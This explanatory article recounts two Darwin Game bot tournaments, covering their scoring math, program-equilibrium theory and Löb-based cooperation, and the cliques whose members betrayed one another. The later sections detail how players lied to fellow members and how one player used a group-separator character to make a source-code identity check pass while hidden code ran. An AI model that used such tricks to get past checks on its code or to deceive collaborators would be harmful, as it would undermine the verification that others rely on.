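# The Darwin Game bot tournaments: cliques and betrayals

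## The rules, the scoring and the changes made for 2020

The Darwin Game is a tournament in which people write computer programs that bargain in pairs for points. After every round the number of copies of each program rises or falls with its score, so programs that bargain well crowd out the others. Detailed accounts exist of two such tournaments. In both, some players formed a clique by agreeing beforehand that their programs would favour each other.

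The first tournament was the last assignment of a college class called Rational Choice, in which students played a different game each week. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had taken the class, described the tournament from memory in November 2017 and called his figures best recollections. The prize was a plastic shark on a stick, with a plaque dated 2001. About 30 students entered. They described their programs to the professor, who wrote the code.

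The second took place in autumn 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rationality. Its organiser was a member who writes as lsusr. lsusr (2020), in *The Darwin Game*, reprinted Mowshowitz's rules with the changes in brackets and took entries until October 18. The pool held 54 programs, some of them lsusr's own. (A year later lsusr reused the name for *The 2021 Less Wrong Darwin Game* (2021), a different contest in which players designed species that foraged and ate each other.)

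### Turns, pairings and rounds

Each player starts with 100 copies of one program in a common pool. The organiser pairs the copies at random, so a program sometimes plays against itself, and does so more often as its number of copies grows. Each pair plays many turns. On every turn, both programs simultaneously choose a number between 0 and 5. Each program earns its own number in points as long as the sum of the two is no more than 5; otherwise, neither earns anything.

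A round is one set of pairings for the whole pool. The class game had 200 rounds, and each pairing lasted 102 turns. The students knew the number of rounds but not the number of turns, so they couldn't write a program that grabbed extra points on the final turn. Their programs also had no information about the round, earlier pairings, or whether an opponent was a copy of itself.

Mowshowitz and lsusr both present the game as a variation on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A commenter on lsusr's announcement objected that a turn of the Darwin Game is really the Nash bargaining game, where two sides make demands on a fixed sum and get nothing if the demands are incompatible. lsusr conceded that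 the prisoner's dilemma was just the better-known name. The difference matters for strategy because a program facing a steady 3 gains nothing by playing 3 in return. Its best reply on any single turn is 2, but that rewards the opponent for playing 3.

Two programs can share at most 5 points a turn. They can split them evenly by taking turns playing 3 while the other plays 2, so that each averages 2.5. Players call this cooperating. A program attacks when it keeps playing 3 or more, and folds when it accepts 2 against an attacker.

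At the end of a round the organiser adds up the points of all copies of a program. The program's fraction of all points scored becomes its fraction of the next round's pool, its share. If $s$ is a program's share, $a$ its average score per pairing and $A$ the average score across the whole pool, the new share is

$$s' = s \times \frac{a}{A}$$

Suppose a program holds 10% of the pool and scores 200 points per pairing, while every other program scores 250, the score for full cooperation over 100 turns. The pool's average is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 250 = 245, so the program's new share is 0.1 × 200 / 245, or about 8.2%. This loss compounds, and if the scores stayed the same for ten rounds, the program's share would fall to about 1.2%. Very small advantages also compound. If only two programs are left and one scores 1% more than the other, the ratio between their shares grows about sevenfold in 200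 rounds.

### The cost of cooperating with a copy

A program that becomes common often plays against itself, so it needs to cooperate well with its own copies. But two copies of a program that uses no randomness see the same history and make the same move every turn. They can both play 2, which wastes a point a turn, or both play 3, which earns nothing. To start alternating between 2 and 3, they must first play different numbers, which requires randomness.

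Suppose each copy plays 2 with probability $p$ and 3 otherwise, until the two moves differ. With probability $p^2$ both play 2 and jointly lose 1 of the 5 points. With probability $(1-p)^2$ both play 3 and lose all 5. With probability $2p(1-p)$ the moves differ, nothing is lost, and the alternation can start. The expected joint loss over the whole process is therefore

$$\frac{p^2 + 5(1-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

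At $p = 0.5$ this comes to 3 points. The minimum is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24 points, at $p$ close to 0.69. Choosing 2 and 3 with equal probability ends the deadlock fastest, but a tie at 3 loses five times as many points as a tie at 2, so favouring 2 reduces the expected loss. One reader of Mowshowitz's posts found a scheme that reduces the loss to about 2.10 by occasionally playing 1.

A loss of 2.24 points is less than half a percent of the 510 that two copies can share in 102 turns. But every program in the class game lost a similar amount, and in the last rounds, when all the survivors cooperate with each other, little else separates them.

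### Seven types of program

Before the class game Mowshowitz sorted the programs he expected to meet into seven types.

- AttackBot attacks and never gives up.
- BullyBot attacks, but settles for an even split if the opponent holds out.
- CarefulBot cooperates, and punishes attackers harshly.
- DefenseBot cooperates and never lets itself be outscored, but does not punish beyond that.
- EquityBot cooperates and will let itself be outscored, so long as the attacker ends up with less than cooperation would have paid.
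- FoldBot cooperates, and gives in to an attacker by accepting 2 against 3.
- GoofBot stands for everything odd, such as programs that play at random.

He thought that CarefulBot was strictly worse than DefenseBot and that GoofBot was hopeless. The real choice among cooperators was between DefenseBot, EquityBot and FoldBot, and it depended on what each did against a program that plays 3 every turn. The table assumes that the attacker cooperates with its own copies, that EquityBot responds to an attack by alternating 2 and 3, and that only the attacker and its opponent are left in the pool.

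| Cooperator | Its points per turn | Attacker's points per turn | Share above which the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBot | 2 | 3 | any |
| EquityBot | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| DefenseBot | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last column follows from the growth rule. Against EquityBots, an attacker with share $x$ averages $2.5x + 1.5(1-x)$ points per turn, and the EquityBots average $x + 2.5(1-x)$. These averages are equal at $x = 0.4$. Against FoldBots, the attacker averages half a point more per turn than they do, whatever its share.

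Which program is best therefore changes as the tournament goes on. The opening pool contains whatever people submitted, and a program does well there by collecting as many points as possible from anyone. Folding works at this stage because 2 points a turn from an attacker is better than 1 or none, and a larger share of the pool means more pairings against one's own copies later. Attacking works badly because it wastes many turns testing opponents, most of which will not fold.

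In the middle of the game each program faces the ones that did well in the opening, and giving in to attackers, as FoldBots do, can backfire. FoldBots in effect rely on DefenseBots and EquityBots to deprive the attackers of points. But while any attackers survive, FoldBots outscore these more stubborn cooperators and gradually replace them. This does no harm if the attackers die out in time, but one that survives ends up in a pool of FoldBots, where it cannot lose. Mowshowitz's rule was that surrender is acceptable only to an opponent that others will eliminate before one's own share grows too large.

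Late in the game, two or three programs remain, and a program that lets a rival outscore it even slightly in every pairing will shrink until it is gone. A DefenseBot is the safe choice by then, if it has enough copies. A student in the class game had to choose one compromise for all three stages because the program could not distinguish between rounds.

### What lsusr changed

lsusr removed that last restriction. In 2020 a program received the round number, so it could fold early and harden later. Mowshowitz, who entered this game as well, used the option in a very short program. After a turn on which the two numbers added up to more than 5, it played 3 if it was behind on points and the round number was above 5, and otherwise played 2.

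A larger change emerged in the comments, where lsusr told a player who asked that programs could read their opponents' source code, and supplied a function that returned it as text. A program could also run that code to predict its opponent's moves, though this carried some risk and the time limit was tight. Players who could program wrote their own entries in Python or Hy, a related language, and lsusr coded simple ones for the rest.

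lsusr also added some "silly bots" to liven up the early rounds. Several of these were easy prey. A program that always plays 0 hands 5 points a turn to any opponent that plays 5, twice what cooperation pays, so the opening rewarded players who had written code to spot such cases. Each pairing would last at least 100 turns (lsusr settled on exactly 100), and the tournament would run until the pool stopped changing instead of ending at round 200.

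lsusr wrote that coordinating with other people was "encouraged", but only with those whose LessWrong accounts predated the announcement. This limit was meant to stop anyone from entering several times under different names and colluding with themselves.

Players complained most about the change to pairings between copies of the same program. lsusr automatically gave each copy the maximum of 2.5 points a turn, which removed the symmetry problem and the points lost to it. One player thought this made the game less interesting and feared that whoever took a big early lead would win. The same player noted that a program able to read its opponent's code could recognise a copy of itself anyway. Another asked whether surviving in a pool made up mostly of one's own copies wasn't part of the point. A third said he would probably have taken part, but because of the rule would probably ignore the contest.

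Free self-cooperation also raised a worry about crude attackers. In the class game, a program that always played 3 scored zero against its own copies, so it could never fill the pool. Under the new rule it could, and one commenter predicted that it would be the simple program most likely to win. Another replied that it would score almost nothing against programs that copied their opponent's last move, while those programs would do well against each other.

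lsusr at first declined to explain the rule, on the ground that an explanation would give away strategy, and later offered two reasons. Having promised to write programs for non-programmers, lsusr did not want to implement a pile of "bad crypto systems written by non-specialists", meaning home-made schemes for recognising one's own copies. The other reason was that good game design should reward early aggression.

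The player who worried about early leads had reason to. Mowshowitz, commenting on lsusr's *The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020), observed that once all the remaining programs are cooperating, the one with the largest share wins. Suppose two different programs each lose $c$ points per pairing while getting their alternation started, and two copies of the same program lose none. A program with share $s$ then averages $250 - c(1-s)$ points, which rises with $s$. The effect is slight. With $c$ around 1.1, a program holding 40% of the pool beats one holding 30% by roughly a tenth of a point in 250. But it always favours the leader, and no rule offsets it. Mowshowitz noted one exception. If one program always opens with 2 and the other always with 3, they lose nothing, and over an even number of turns neither gains on the other.

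### Programs that read each other's code

lsusr opened the source code, which brought the tournament close to a problem that game theorists had studied for decades. In its simplest form, two players each submit a program for a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and showed that cooperation is possible in such an equilibrium, although it is impossible in an equilibrium of the ordinary one-shot game.

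His example is a program that compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is worse than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Howard and McAfee had each described the same program earlier, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Tennenholtz's general result is that program equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure alone. In a single turn of the Darwin Game, an opponent who plays 5 can hold anyone to zero, so every division of the 5 points qualifies, and the theory gives no reason to expect an even split.

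The copy check is too strict to be useful among strangers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that it rejects a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a C++ version and a Python version that defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A player can add a list of other acceptable texts, but the players then have to agree in advance on what it includes.

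Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard axiom system for arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot will never cooperate with an opponent that defects against it.

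Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even if they share no code. This is much less obvious, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of P existed, each FairBot would find the proof it was looking for and cooperate, which would make P true. The axiom system can prove this implication from the text of the two programs alone. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

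A FairBot with no limit on its proof search might never halt. Critch showed that versions restricted to proofs below a fixed length also cooperate, if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked this kind of bounded proof-based cooperation by computer, using the proof language Lean. How high the limit must be in practice is still an open problem on Levine's list.

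## The class game: a clique that recognised members by a signal

The class tournament decided who won the Golden Shark, a plastic shark awarded for the best performance in the course. Mowshowitz stood second, behind a student named David. David used the class mailing list to recruit a large group, whose members agreed to open every pairing by playing 2, then 0, then 2. If the opponent did the same, they would cooperate, using randomness to settle who played 3 first. Otherwise, they would play 3 for the rest of the pairing. A program that follows this agreement is called a CliqueBot. A large enough group would starve everyone else of points and share the victory, and David would take the shark and a guaranteed A+. Mowshowitz learned of the agreement only after the first round.

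### What the signal cost

When two members met, they jointly scored 4, 0 and 4 points on the first three turns, 7 short of the possible 15. That loss was about 1.4% of the 510 points available to them, and they still had to start alternating. Outsiders scored more than members during the signal. Against an opponent that mixed 2s and 3s evenly, a member earned 4 points while the opponent averaged 7.5.

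One of Mowshowitz's readers asked why the group had not chosen 2-1-2. With that signal, two members would have lost a total of 5 points instead of 7, and a member would have earned one extra point from nearly every outsider. Mowshowitz agreed that it was better, and guessed that the group had feared other programs might open with 2-1 by chance. He suggested 2-5-2. Two members would still lose a total of 7 points, but an outsider that played 2 or 3 on the second turn would earn nothing on that turn.

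Strategies in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma face a similar handicap. Any recognition signal more complex than constant cooperation has to include a defection, according to *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), a study of strategies competing in simulated populations. In all but the smallest populations, the strategies that spread best when rare never defected first. David's group avoided the problem by starting large. Mowshowitz thought the three signalling turns would have been a "killer handicap" with far fewer members.

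### Critical mass

A clique loses points by attacking outsiders, and it gains on them only if it makes up more than a certain share of the pool, its critical mass. Mowshowitz gave no formula for this share, so the one below is derived from the scoring rules. It ignores the opening turns and covers FoldBots, which give in to attackers, and the more stubborn EquityBots and DefenseBots. Losses are measured against an even split of 2.5 points each.

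| Outsider | CliqueBot's points per turn | Outsider's points per turn | CliqueBot's loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBot | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| EquityBot | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| DefenseBot | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

Let $c$ be the CliqueBots' share and $o$ the outsiders' share. Let $l$ be a CliqueBot's loss against an outsider and $L$ the joint loss. Everyone else splits the points evenly, so a CliqueBot averages $2.5 - o\,l$ points per turn and the whole pool averages $2.5 - c\,o\,L$. The clique grows if the first figure is larger, which means

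$$cL > l$$

If the outsiders are all of one type, this gives the thresholds that any attacker faces, which are 40% against EquityBots and 50% against DefenseBots. There is no threshold against FoldBots, where $l$ is negative.

In a mixed pool, $l$ and $L$ are averages over the outsiders, so they change with the mix. Before Mowshowitz published the results, a commenter worked through pools of CliqueBots, programs that fold to them, and programs that answer 3 with 3. A clique with 28% of the pool won if 31% folded and 41% answered with 3, but lost if 30% folded and 42% answered with 3. A clique with 18% won if 46% folded and 36% answered with 3, but lost if 45% folded and 37% answered with 3.

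These winning cliques are far below the thresholds for pools of DefenseBots or EquityBots alone. By the formula, the clique with 28% would need 42% to grow in the first round, so it shrinks at first. But its attacks hurt the DefenseBots more than the FoldBots, which gradually take over the outsiders' part of the pool. Once FoldBots outnumber DefenseBots five to one, a clique of any size grows. With the payoffs in the table, the clique falls from 28% to about 7% in fifteen rounds and then recovers. With the same payoffs, it also recovers in the pool where the commenter had a 28% clique losing, so the exact boundary must depend on details the table leaves out, such as the turns programs spend settling into a pattern. The commenter also expected such details to affect the outcome.

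### When betrayal pays

David and two other members submitted MimicBots, Mowshowitz's name for programs that sent the signal and cooperated with the clique, as CliqueBots did, but also cooperated with outsiders.

A MimicBot earns 2.5 points a turn from everyone, while a loyal member earns 3, 1.5 or 0 from an outsider, depending on its type. If $f$, $e$ and $d$ are the shares of FoldBots, EquityBots and DefenseBots, the loyal member does better only if

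$$\frac{f}{2} > e + 2.5d$$

FoldBots would have to outnumber EquityBots by more than two to one in a pool without DefenseBots, and DefenseBots by more than five to one in a pool without EquityBots.

The clique's size does not appear in this condition. Betrayal raises a member's score whenever $l$ is positive, which is also the only case in which a clique needs a critical mass. So in any round in which the clique depends on its numbers, each member would score more by betraying it. MimicBots don't count towards the critical mass because they cause outsiders no losses, and the $c$ in the formula covers only the programs that attack.

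Evolutionary biologists call a version of this problem the green-beard effect. William D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible tag, such as a green beard, and makes them help others with the same tag. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* explains that if tag and behaviour can evolve separately, cheaters who display the tag without helping will spread. David's MimicBots were less parasitic than such cheaters. They gave loyal members the full 2.5 points and left them only the task of attacking outsiders, which lost points.

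A more sophisticated signal would not have exposed them. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe teams of programs that they entered in competitions in 2004 and 2005. In one team, "Hitmen" let a single "Godfather" exploit them and defected against everyone else. The two types recognised each other by their opening moves, then repeated the exchange after 8, 15, 19 or 26 turns. In each exchange, the Godfather encoded the interval before the next one, so a stranger that matched the opening by luck would soon fail a later check. The Godfather won the main league in 2005 with the help of 20 Hitmen. But Slany and Kienreich wrote all the team's programs themselves and only had to keep strangers out. David knew the whole protocol, and his program treated members as agreed. It broke the agreement only when paired with outsiders, and the loyal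 programs could not detect what happened in those pairings.

### How the game went

The professor ran the tournament on a Friday night, on a website with a live scoreboard and a message board. After one round, as Mowshowitz remembered it, the three defectors had grown from 100 copies to about 130 each, he had about 109, and one other player had a similar number. The loyal members had about 98. Everyone else did worse, and a program that played 3 every turn did especially badly.

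The loyal members quickly worked out what had happened and were furious. Their bots each scored about three quarters of what a defector scored, and their numbers shrank slowly at first and then faster. The professor called them the defectors' "packed lunch". Attackers and oddities also died out, as did the DefenseBot-like programs, which had earned nothing from the CliqueBots.

All the survivors cooperated with each other, and soon only Mowshowitz and the three defectors were left. He thought he had won. Two defectors lost 7 points whenever they met, while two copies of his program lost about 3 getting started, and he also gained on a defector whenever it played its 0. If his program and the defectors then split the remaining turns evenly, it should have steadily displaced them, whatever its share of the population. Instead, it was slowly shrinking when the game ended after round 200. He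 suspected a bug, or that the others were exploiting him slightly in the early turns, but he never saw their programs.

David had the least efficient program of the four and finished fourth. Mowshowitz did not win either, so the winner was one of the other two defectors, whom he does not name. Mowshowitz had done well enough to take the Golden Shark for the course.

### Whether the members should have seen it coming

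At a party afterwards, the other students wanted to talk about how awful David was. Mowshowitz suggested that David's betrayal had been entirely predictable, since anyone who cared about winning would send the signal and then cooperate with outsiders anyway, but the others refused to consider this.

The calculation above supports him, and so does a comment that one reader posted before the results appeared. The reader called it the "obvious choice" to send the clique's signal and otherwise play as a DefenseBot, and strongly suspected that someone would win by defecting from the clique. The reader added that the others could not retaliate, because a defector behaves like a loyal member towards the clique, and a program that punished it would have to stop cooperating with loyal members too. But this reader knew that the story was a puzzle. The students had an agreement with classmates, and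 their anger suggests that they had taken it as a promise.

Another reader objected that a real group would notice who was defecting and gang up on them. The students did notice after one round, but the professor already had their programs, so they could not respond. Mowshowitz agreed that a more realistic version would have to deal with this.

He also thought that about two more loyal members would have reversed the outcome, which is consistent with his figures. If the defectors' 130 copies correspond to full cooperation, the formula above puts the loyal members' share at (130 − 100)/(130 − 98), or about 94%, of their critical mass. A clique of a dozen would then have been one member short, or somewhat more if outsiders were also losing points by fighting each other. He does not give the clique's size. He believed that with those extra members the clique would have wiped out everyone who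 did not send the signal, including him, so David may have missed out on the shark because he betrayed the clique.

His suggestion that 2-5-2 might have been enough on its own is harder to support. An outsider would have lost 2 or 3 points in each pairing with a member, out of the roughly 200 that outsiders like Mowshowitz were averaging. That would have lowered the whole pool's average by less than half a percent, but the loyal members were 2% short.

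### No right answer

Mowshowitz listed many other ways the game could have gone. Each outsider would have scored more by folding to the CliqueBots, but if enough had folded, the clique would have won. The clique might also have died early after sustaining so many FoldBots that a BullyBot, which attacks but settles with stubborn opponents, could take over. He thought that in some pools no additional entry could win, because the program that would otherwise win relied on poisoning the pool, and a second program like it would ruin both. He concluded that the game has no right answer and no equilibrium.

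The second half of that claim is too strong if the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma is any guide. When its end is uncertain and sufficiently distant, that game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by switching strategy alone. But it has no evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that outperforms every newcomer that arrives in small numbers. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains that a population can leave any of these equilibria. For example, in a population that plays tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, unconditional cooperators do equally well and can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, unconditional defectors can invade by exploiting them.

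Mowshowitz's route from FoldBots to a winning BullyBot is much the same. The result does not apply directly to the Darwin Game, because the payoffs are different and nobody can add a program after the start. The population settles down within one tournament, and the instability would appear between tournaments, as players adapted to the last winner.

Mowshowitz guessed that if the same students treated a second tournament purely as a game, they would no longer trust each other enough to form a coalition. Most would submit cooperative programs with no signal, and small gains in the opening turns would decide the winner. Since everyone would expect attackers to die out quickly, players would be tempted to give in to them, and a well-built BullyBot, which he would have been tempted to try, might survive long enough to win. If the students also considered life outside the game, he expected them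 to use outside incentives to hold a coalition together, which he called "the rise of a true CliqueBot".

In *Mazes Sequence Roundup Final Thoughts and Paths Forward* he listed "The Rise of Cliquebot" as the next instalment of the story, but was unsure whether it would lead where he wanted to go. Two years later he commented that almost none of the ideas in that post had been followed up, by him or anyone else.

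## The 2020 clique: members recognised by their source code

Nothing in the class game had forced David's program to do what he had agreed to. Vanilla_cabs, a player in the 2020 tournament, thought the first clique had lacked a way to enforce its agreement, and that open source code could provide one. In a comment under *The Darwin Game*, Vanilla_cabs proposed that the members of a new clique all submit one shared program, CloneBot, which would check that its opponent had the same code. Vanilla_cabs claimed there was no way to cheat this.

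This is the exact-copy check of program equilibrium theory, except that it covered everything but one function, the payload, which each player could write freely. Players who submit identical programs can only tie, and Vanilla_cabs added the payload to have a chance to win. The clones would observe a truce until a fixed round, 90 in the final version, by which time the outsiders should be gone. From then on, each clone that met another would run its payload.

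The design was meant to rule out a betrayal like David's. A member who wanted CloneBot to be kinder to outsiders would have to change the shared code, and the other clones would then treat the changed program as an outsider.

### How CloneBot worked

At the start of each pairing CloneBot fetched two texts, its own source code and its opponent's, and compared them in three steps.

1. It broke both texts into lines, converted tabs to spaces, removed spaces from the ends of lines and joined the lines up again, so that harmless differences in formatting would not count.
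2. It cut each text at the line that opens the payload function. Everything before the cut had to match.
3. It checked that every line of the opponent's code after the cut, unless blank, began with at least eight spaces. Python uses indentation to decide which function a line belongs to, so this rule would keep a member's own code inside the payload.

An opponent that passed was a clone, and the two then had to settle which would play 3 first. CloneBot did this before the first turn, without losing any points, by comparing their payloads, the only part of the code that differed. It added the difference in the payloads' lengths to the round number. If the sum was odd, the clone whose payload came first alphabetically opened with 3, and if it was even, the other one did. After that, each clone copied its opponent's last move, so they took turns playing 3 and each scored 250 points over 100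 turns.

Another player had suggested using alphabetical order and reversing it every round. Vanilla_cabs added the lengths because order alone would have treated members unevenly. The clone at the top of the alphabet would have opened with 3 against every other clone in one round and with 2 against all of them in the next, while clones in the middle would have had a mixture. It turned out not to matter who went first, because each pairing had an even number of turns, but the players didn't know that beforehand. Two identical payloads would still have tied, so Vanilla_cabs told members to put a personal phrase in theirs.

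The treatment of outsiders was harder to get right. The first plan was that a large clique would play 3 against them, and a small one would cooperate without letting itself be outscored. A player then suggested cooperating early and attacking later, and Vanilla_cabs tied CloneBot's hostility to the round number. Suppose CloneBot had just played 3 against an outsider's 2, so that it was CloneBot's turn to play 2. In round $r$ it did so with probability

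$$\min\left(1,\ 1.2\left(1 - \frac{r}{60}\right)\right)$$

which is 1 until round 10, one half at round 35 and zero from round 60. Otherwise it played 3 again and clashed with any outsider that expected its turn. An outsider that had accepted 2 twice running got no turn at any stage. Programs that attacked CloneBot in the early rounds got something, but less than cooperation would have paid, much as they would from an EquityBot.

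The clique's programs could read the round number but not their share of the pool, so the schedule for starving outsiders relied on a guess about when the clique would reach critical mass. Vanilla_cabs wanted to start as soon as the clique was large enough and, worried about giving greedy opponents too long a lead, considered completing the change by round 30 instead of 60. Changing too early was also risky. In an unofficial run that lsusr described in *The Darwin Game*, the clones had lost a little ground by round 20, and Multicore, a member of the clique, commented that without critical mass the clones' growing hostility would hurt them more than their opponents.

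### Recruiting ten members

No one wants to join a clique that is too small to win, so Vanilla_cabs asked for conditional pledges. Players wrote privately to say that they would join if enough others did. If at least six had pledged a few days before the deadline, Vanilla_cabs would publish their names, and each of them had to submit a CloneBot. Otherwise, the plan would lapse. Players could also roll a die and pledge in public if it came up 6. Vanilla_cabs did not explain the die, but it would have let readers see that pledges were arriving without learning how many. One player who pledged in public required five members in total, and another required eight.

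Until then only Vanilla_cabs knew who the members were. The secrecy was partly meant to stop members from losing heart if too few joined. It also made it harder for them to plot among themselves and gave them a reason to bring useful information to Vanilla_cabs. The number of members was uncertain until late in the week, and two joined in the last two days. Vanilla_cabs then posted ten names under a couplet from Corneille's *Le Cid* in which a force of five hundred grows to three thousand.

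Eight of the ten members submitted clones, which gave the clique about 15% of the opening pool. One submitted nothing, which the source-code check could not prevent because it applied only to submitted programs. The tenth, Multicore, submitted a MimicBot.

Multicore became a member partly because the clique was cautious about sharing its code. Vanilla_cabs had considered publishing the code, but one member wanted it disguised, and outsiders might have adapted to it. Multicore had planned to take the public code without telling anyone. When it became clear that no code would be published, Multicore wrote to ask to join. Vanilla_cabs expected a couple of members to drop out, which would have brought the clique close to its minimum of six, and felt there was no choice but to accept.

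### Measure's objection

A player called Measure argued against the plan before the names were out. Measure assumed, for the sake of argument, that every member who pledged would submit a CloneBot, nobody would get past the check, and no bug would disqualify the clones. The clones would then eliminate everyone else, but the players would be back where they started, in a contest between different programs, so they might as well have let the best program win in the first place. Still, if everyone else went through with the plan, each player would do better by joining.

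Measure contrasted this with an ordinary pledge to provide a public good, which everyone wants but would rather leave to others. In this case, everyone would prefer that it not happen, but would rather take part if it does. Measure called this "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium", which lsusr later quoted in *The Darwin Game*. Measure also asked prospective members how surprised they would be if any of the three assumptions failed.

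Vanilla_cabs replied that the rules made coordination part of the game, though they might not have allowed it if they had written the rules. Vanilla_cabs also argued that other players might be forming cliques in secret, and that the scheme was justified because it substantially improved its members' chances.

Measure's conclusion holds if every player joins, because the truce then eliminates nobody, but it does not hold for a clique of ten in a pool of 54 programs. Most of the original competitors would be gone before the final contest, and an average member would enter it with about a one in ten chance of winning. Members therefore had good reason to want the clique, but outsiders did not, since only one program can win and the members' gains would come at the outsiders' expense. Vanilla_cabs's reply gave a sound reason to join but didn't address whether the clique made the tournament better.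 The more immediate problem was that two of the three assumptions failed.

### A flaw left in as a test

If a Python program defines the same function twice, the second definition replaces the first. The early versions of CloneBot did not guard against this. A member could finish the payload, redefine the function that chooses each move, and play anything while still passing as a clone.

Vanilla_cabs knew about the flaw and left it in to test whether members would report it. A member who did could be trusted to look for subtler flaws. Vanilla_cabs showed the code early to philh, Taleuntum and Lanrian.

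Two of them, philh and Taleuntum, failed. philh was undecided about joining, saw how to exploit the flaw, and began planning an entry called "bastardBot". When Vanilla_cabs asked whether the code was airtight, philh answered, "I don't see anything I want to flag." Vanilla_cabs noticed the wording and thought it about 80% likely that philh was hiding something. Taleuntum had pretended to want to join in order to see the code, and found a related trick that Vanilla_cabs hadn't thought of, using the function Python runs when it creates an object. Taleuntum suspected that the flaw might be a test, and partly for that reason claimed to have been too busy to review the code.

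Lanrian reported the flaw, and Vanilla_cabs closed it. Lanrian later played down the honesty of this, saying the aim was just to belong to a clique that worked. The test was meant to find someone to review the clique's security, and Lanrian was the right person, but Vanilla_cabs never gave Lanrian the job. Lanrian had also asked for CloneBot's random choices to be predictable, so that programs simulating it could play 2 against its 3 instead of clashing. Vanilla_cabs suspected a trick, though the request was sincere. The clique entered the tournament without the security review.

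philh kept trying after the repair. On the pretext of needing some code outside the payload, philh asked for an exception to the eight-space rule, and Vanilla_cabs allowed one exact line, `foo = 'bar'`. philh could find no use for it. Then lsusr told philh, mistakenly, that the line would get a program disqualified, and philh kept quiet in the hope that another member would include it. One did. simon had guessed that the line might be a secret signal for directing help to a favoured member. lsusr admitted the mistake, and simon's program stayed in.

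Taleuntum gave up looking for an exploit and joined "in spirit", but went on deceiving the other members. Simulators are programs that run an opponent's code to predict its moves, and some players had thought of hiding code in their own programs that would crash a simulator and get it disqualified. Lanrian pointed out in the clique's chat that this could hurt the clique, since lsusr restarted the tournament without any disqualified program, and the victim might be a clone. To discourage anyone from using a simulator, Taleuntum falsely replied that they had already submitted a program that crashed simulators.

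Taleuntum then realised that members who wanted to simulate might leave the clique, and so added a second lie, that the method was a friend's idea. This hinted that someone outside the clique was using it too. At least one member believed both stories and said that they might otherwise have submitted a simulator. Another warned Vanilla_cabs that Taleuntum seemed to have a hidden ally. Vanilla_cabs hoped this was true, because extra clones would have been welcome.

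### How Multicore got past the check

Multicore gave Vanilla_cabs notes on other parts of CloneBot and deliberately said nothing about security. When the final version of the check came out on the Friday before the deadline, Multicore started trying to break it.

Multicore first looked for a character that Python would treat as a line break and the check would not. The form feed, an old instruction to printers to start a new page, looked promising, but the check broke lines there too. Multicore then read the part of Python's source code that handles indentation and tried to exploit mixtures of tabs and spaces, but Python 3 rejects any mixture whose meaning depends on the width of a tab.

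On Saturday Multicore reversed the first idea and looked for a character that the check would treat as a line break but Python would not. CloneBot split text with the standard function `splitlines`, which breaks lines at several characters besides the usual newline. One of these is the group separator, a control character with the code 0x1D. Python does not end a line there, and it allows the character inside a comment, which is text that Python ignores from a # sign to the end of the line.

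Multicore took CloneBot's file and replaced every newline in the shared code with a group separator, from the first comment in the function that chooses moves onward, so that the same file could be read in two ways.

| Part of the file | After the check split it into lines | When Python ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the file, up to the first comment in the move function | Shared code | Shared code |
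| Rest of the shared code, including the line that opens the payload | Shared code | One very long comment |
| Multicore's own code | A payload | The rest of the move function |

The check found nothing wrong because the shared text matched and Multicore's own code was indented by at least eight spaces. But Python had skipped the line meant to open the payload, so that code ran on every turn from the first round instead of starting in round 90. The search took more than eight hours.

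Multicore called the program EarlyBirdMimicBot. It alternated with the clones exactly as they did with each other, but was written to treat them like any other opponent once the truce expired. Meanwhile it cooperated with outsiders and exploited weak ones, partly by simulating them. As in the class game, the loyal programs could not detect this.

The members had promised each other that their bots would behave in a certain way, but the check compared the text of the bots' code. Such a check is usually too strict, because it can reject a bot that behaves as promised but is written differently. Vanilla_cabs had made the check lenient about formatting to avoid this, which let Multicore in. A character-by-character comparison would have rejected Multicore's file.

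One member later proposed a similar approach, comparing the shared code without `splitlines` and using line breaks only to check the payload's indentation. Another doubted that the members could have found every hole of this kind, since a line break that Python recognised and the check missed would have seemed just as likely beforehand. Another suggestion was to make members put the whole payload on one line. Vanilla_cabs had feared that this would produce invalid programs, and the member who suggested it conceded that it might have annoyed people enough to make them leave.

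### Helpers, and a pact inside the clique

Multicore also arranged for two people who lacked the time to write a proper entry to each submit PasswordBot, a program Multicore had designed. PasswordBot played 3 on the first two turns. If its opponent played 2 both times, it played 2 for the rest of the pairing; otherwise it kept playing 3. Over 100 turns, an opponent that knew the password could score 298 to PasswordBot's 202. CloneBot's check could not prevent this, because it could examine a member's program but not the other entries that the member had arranged.

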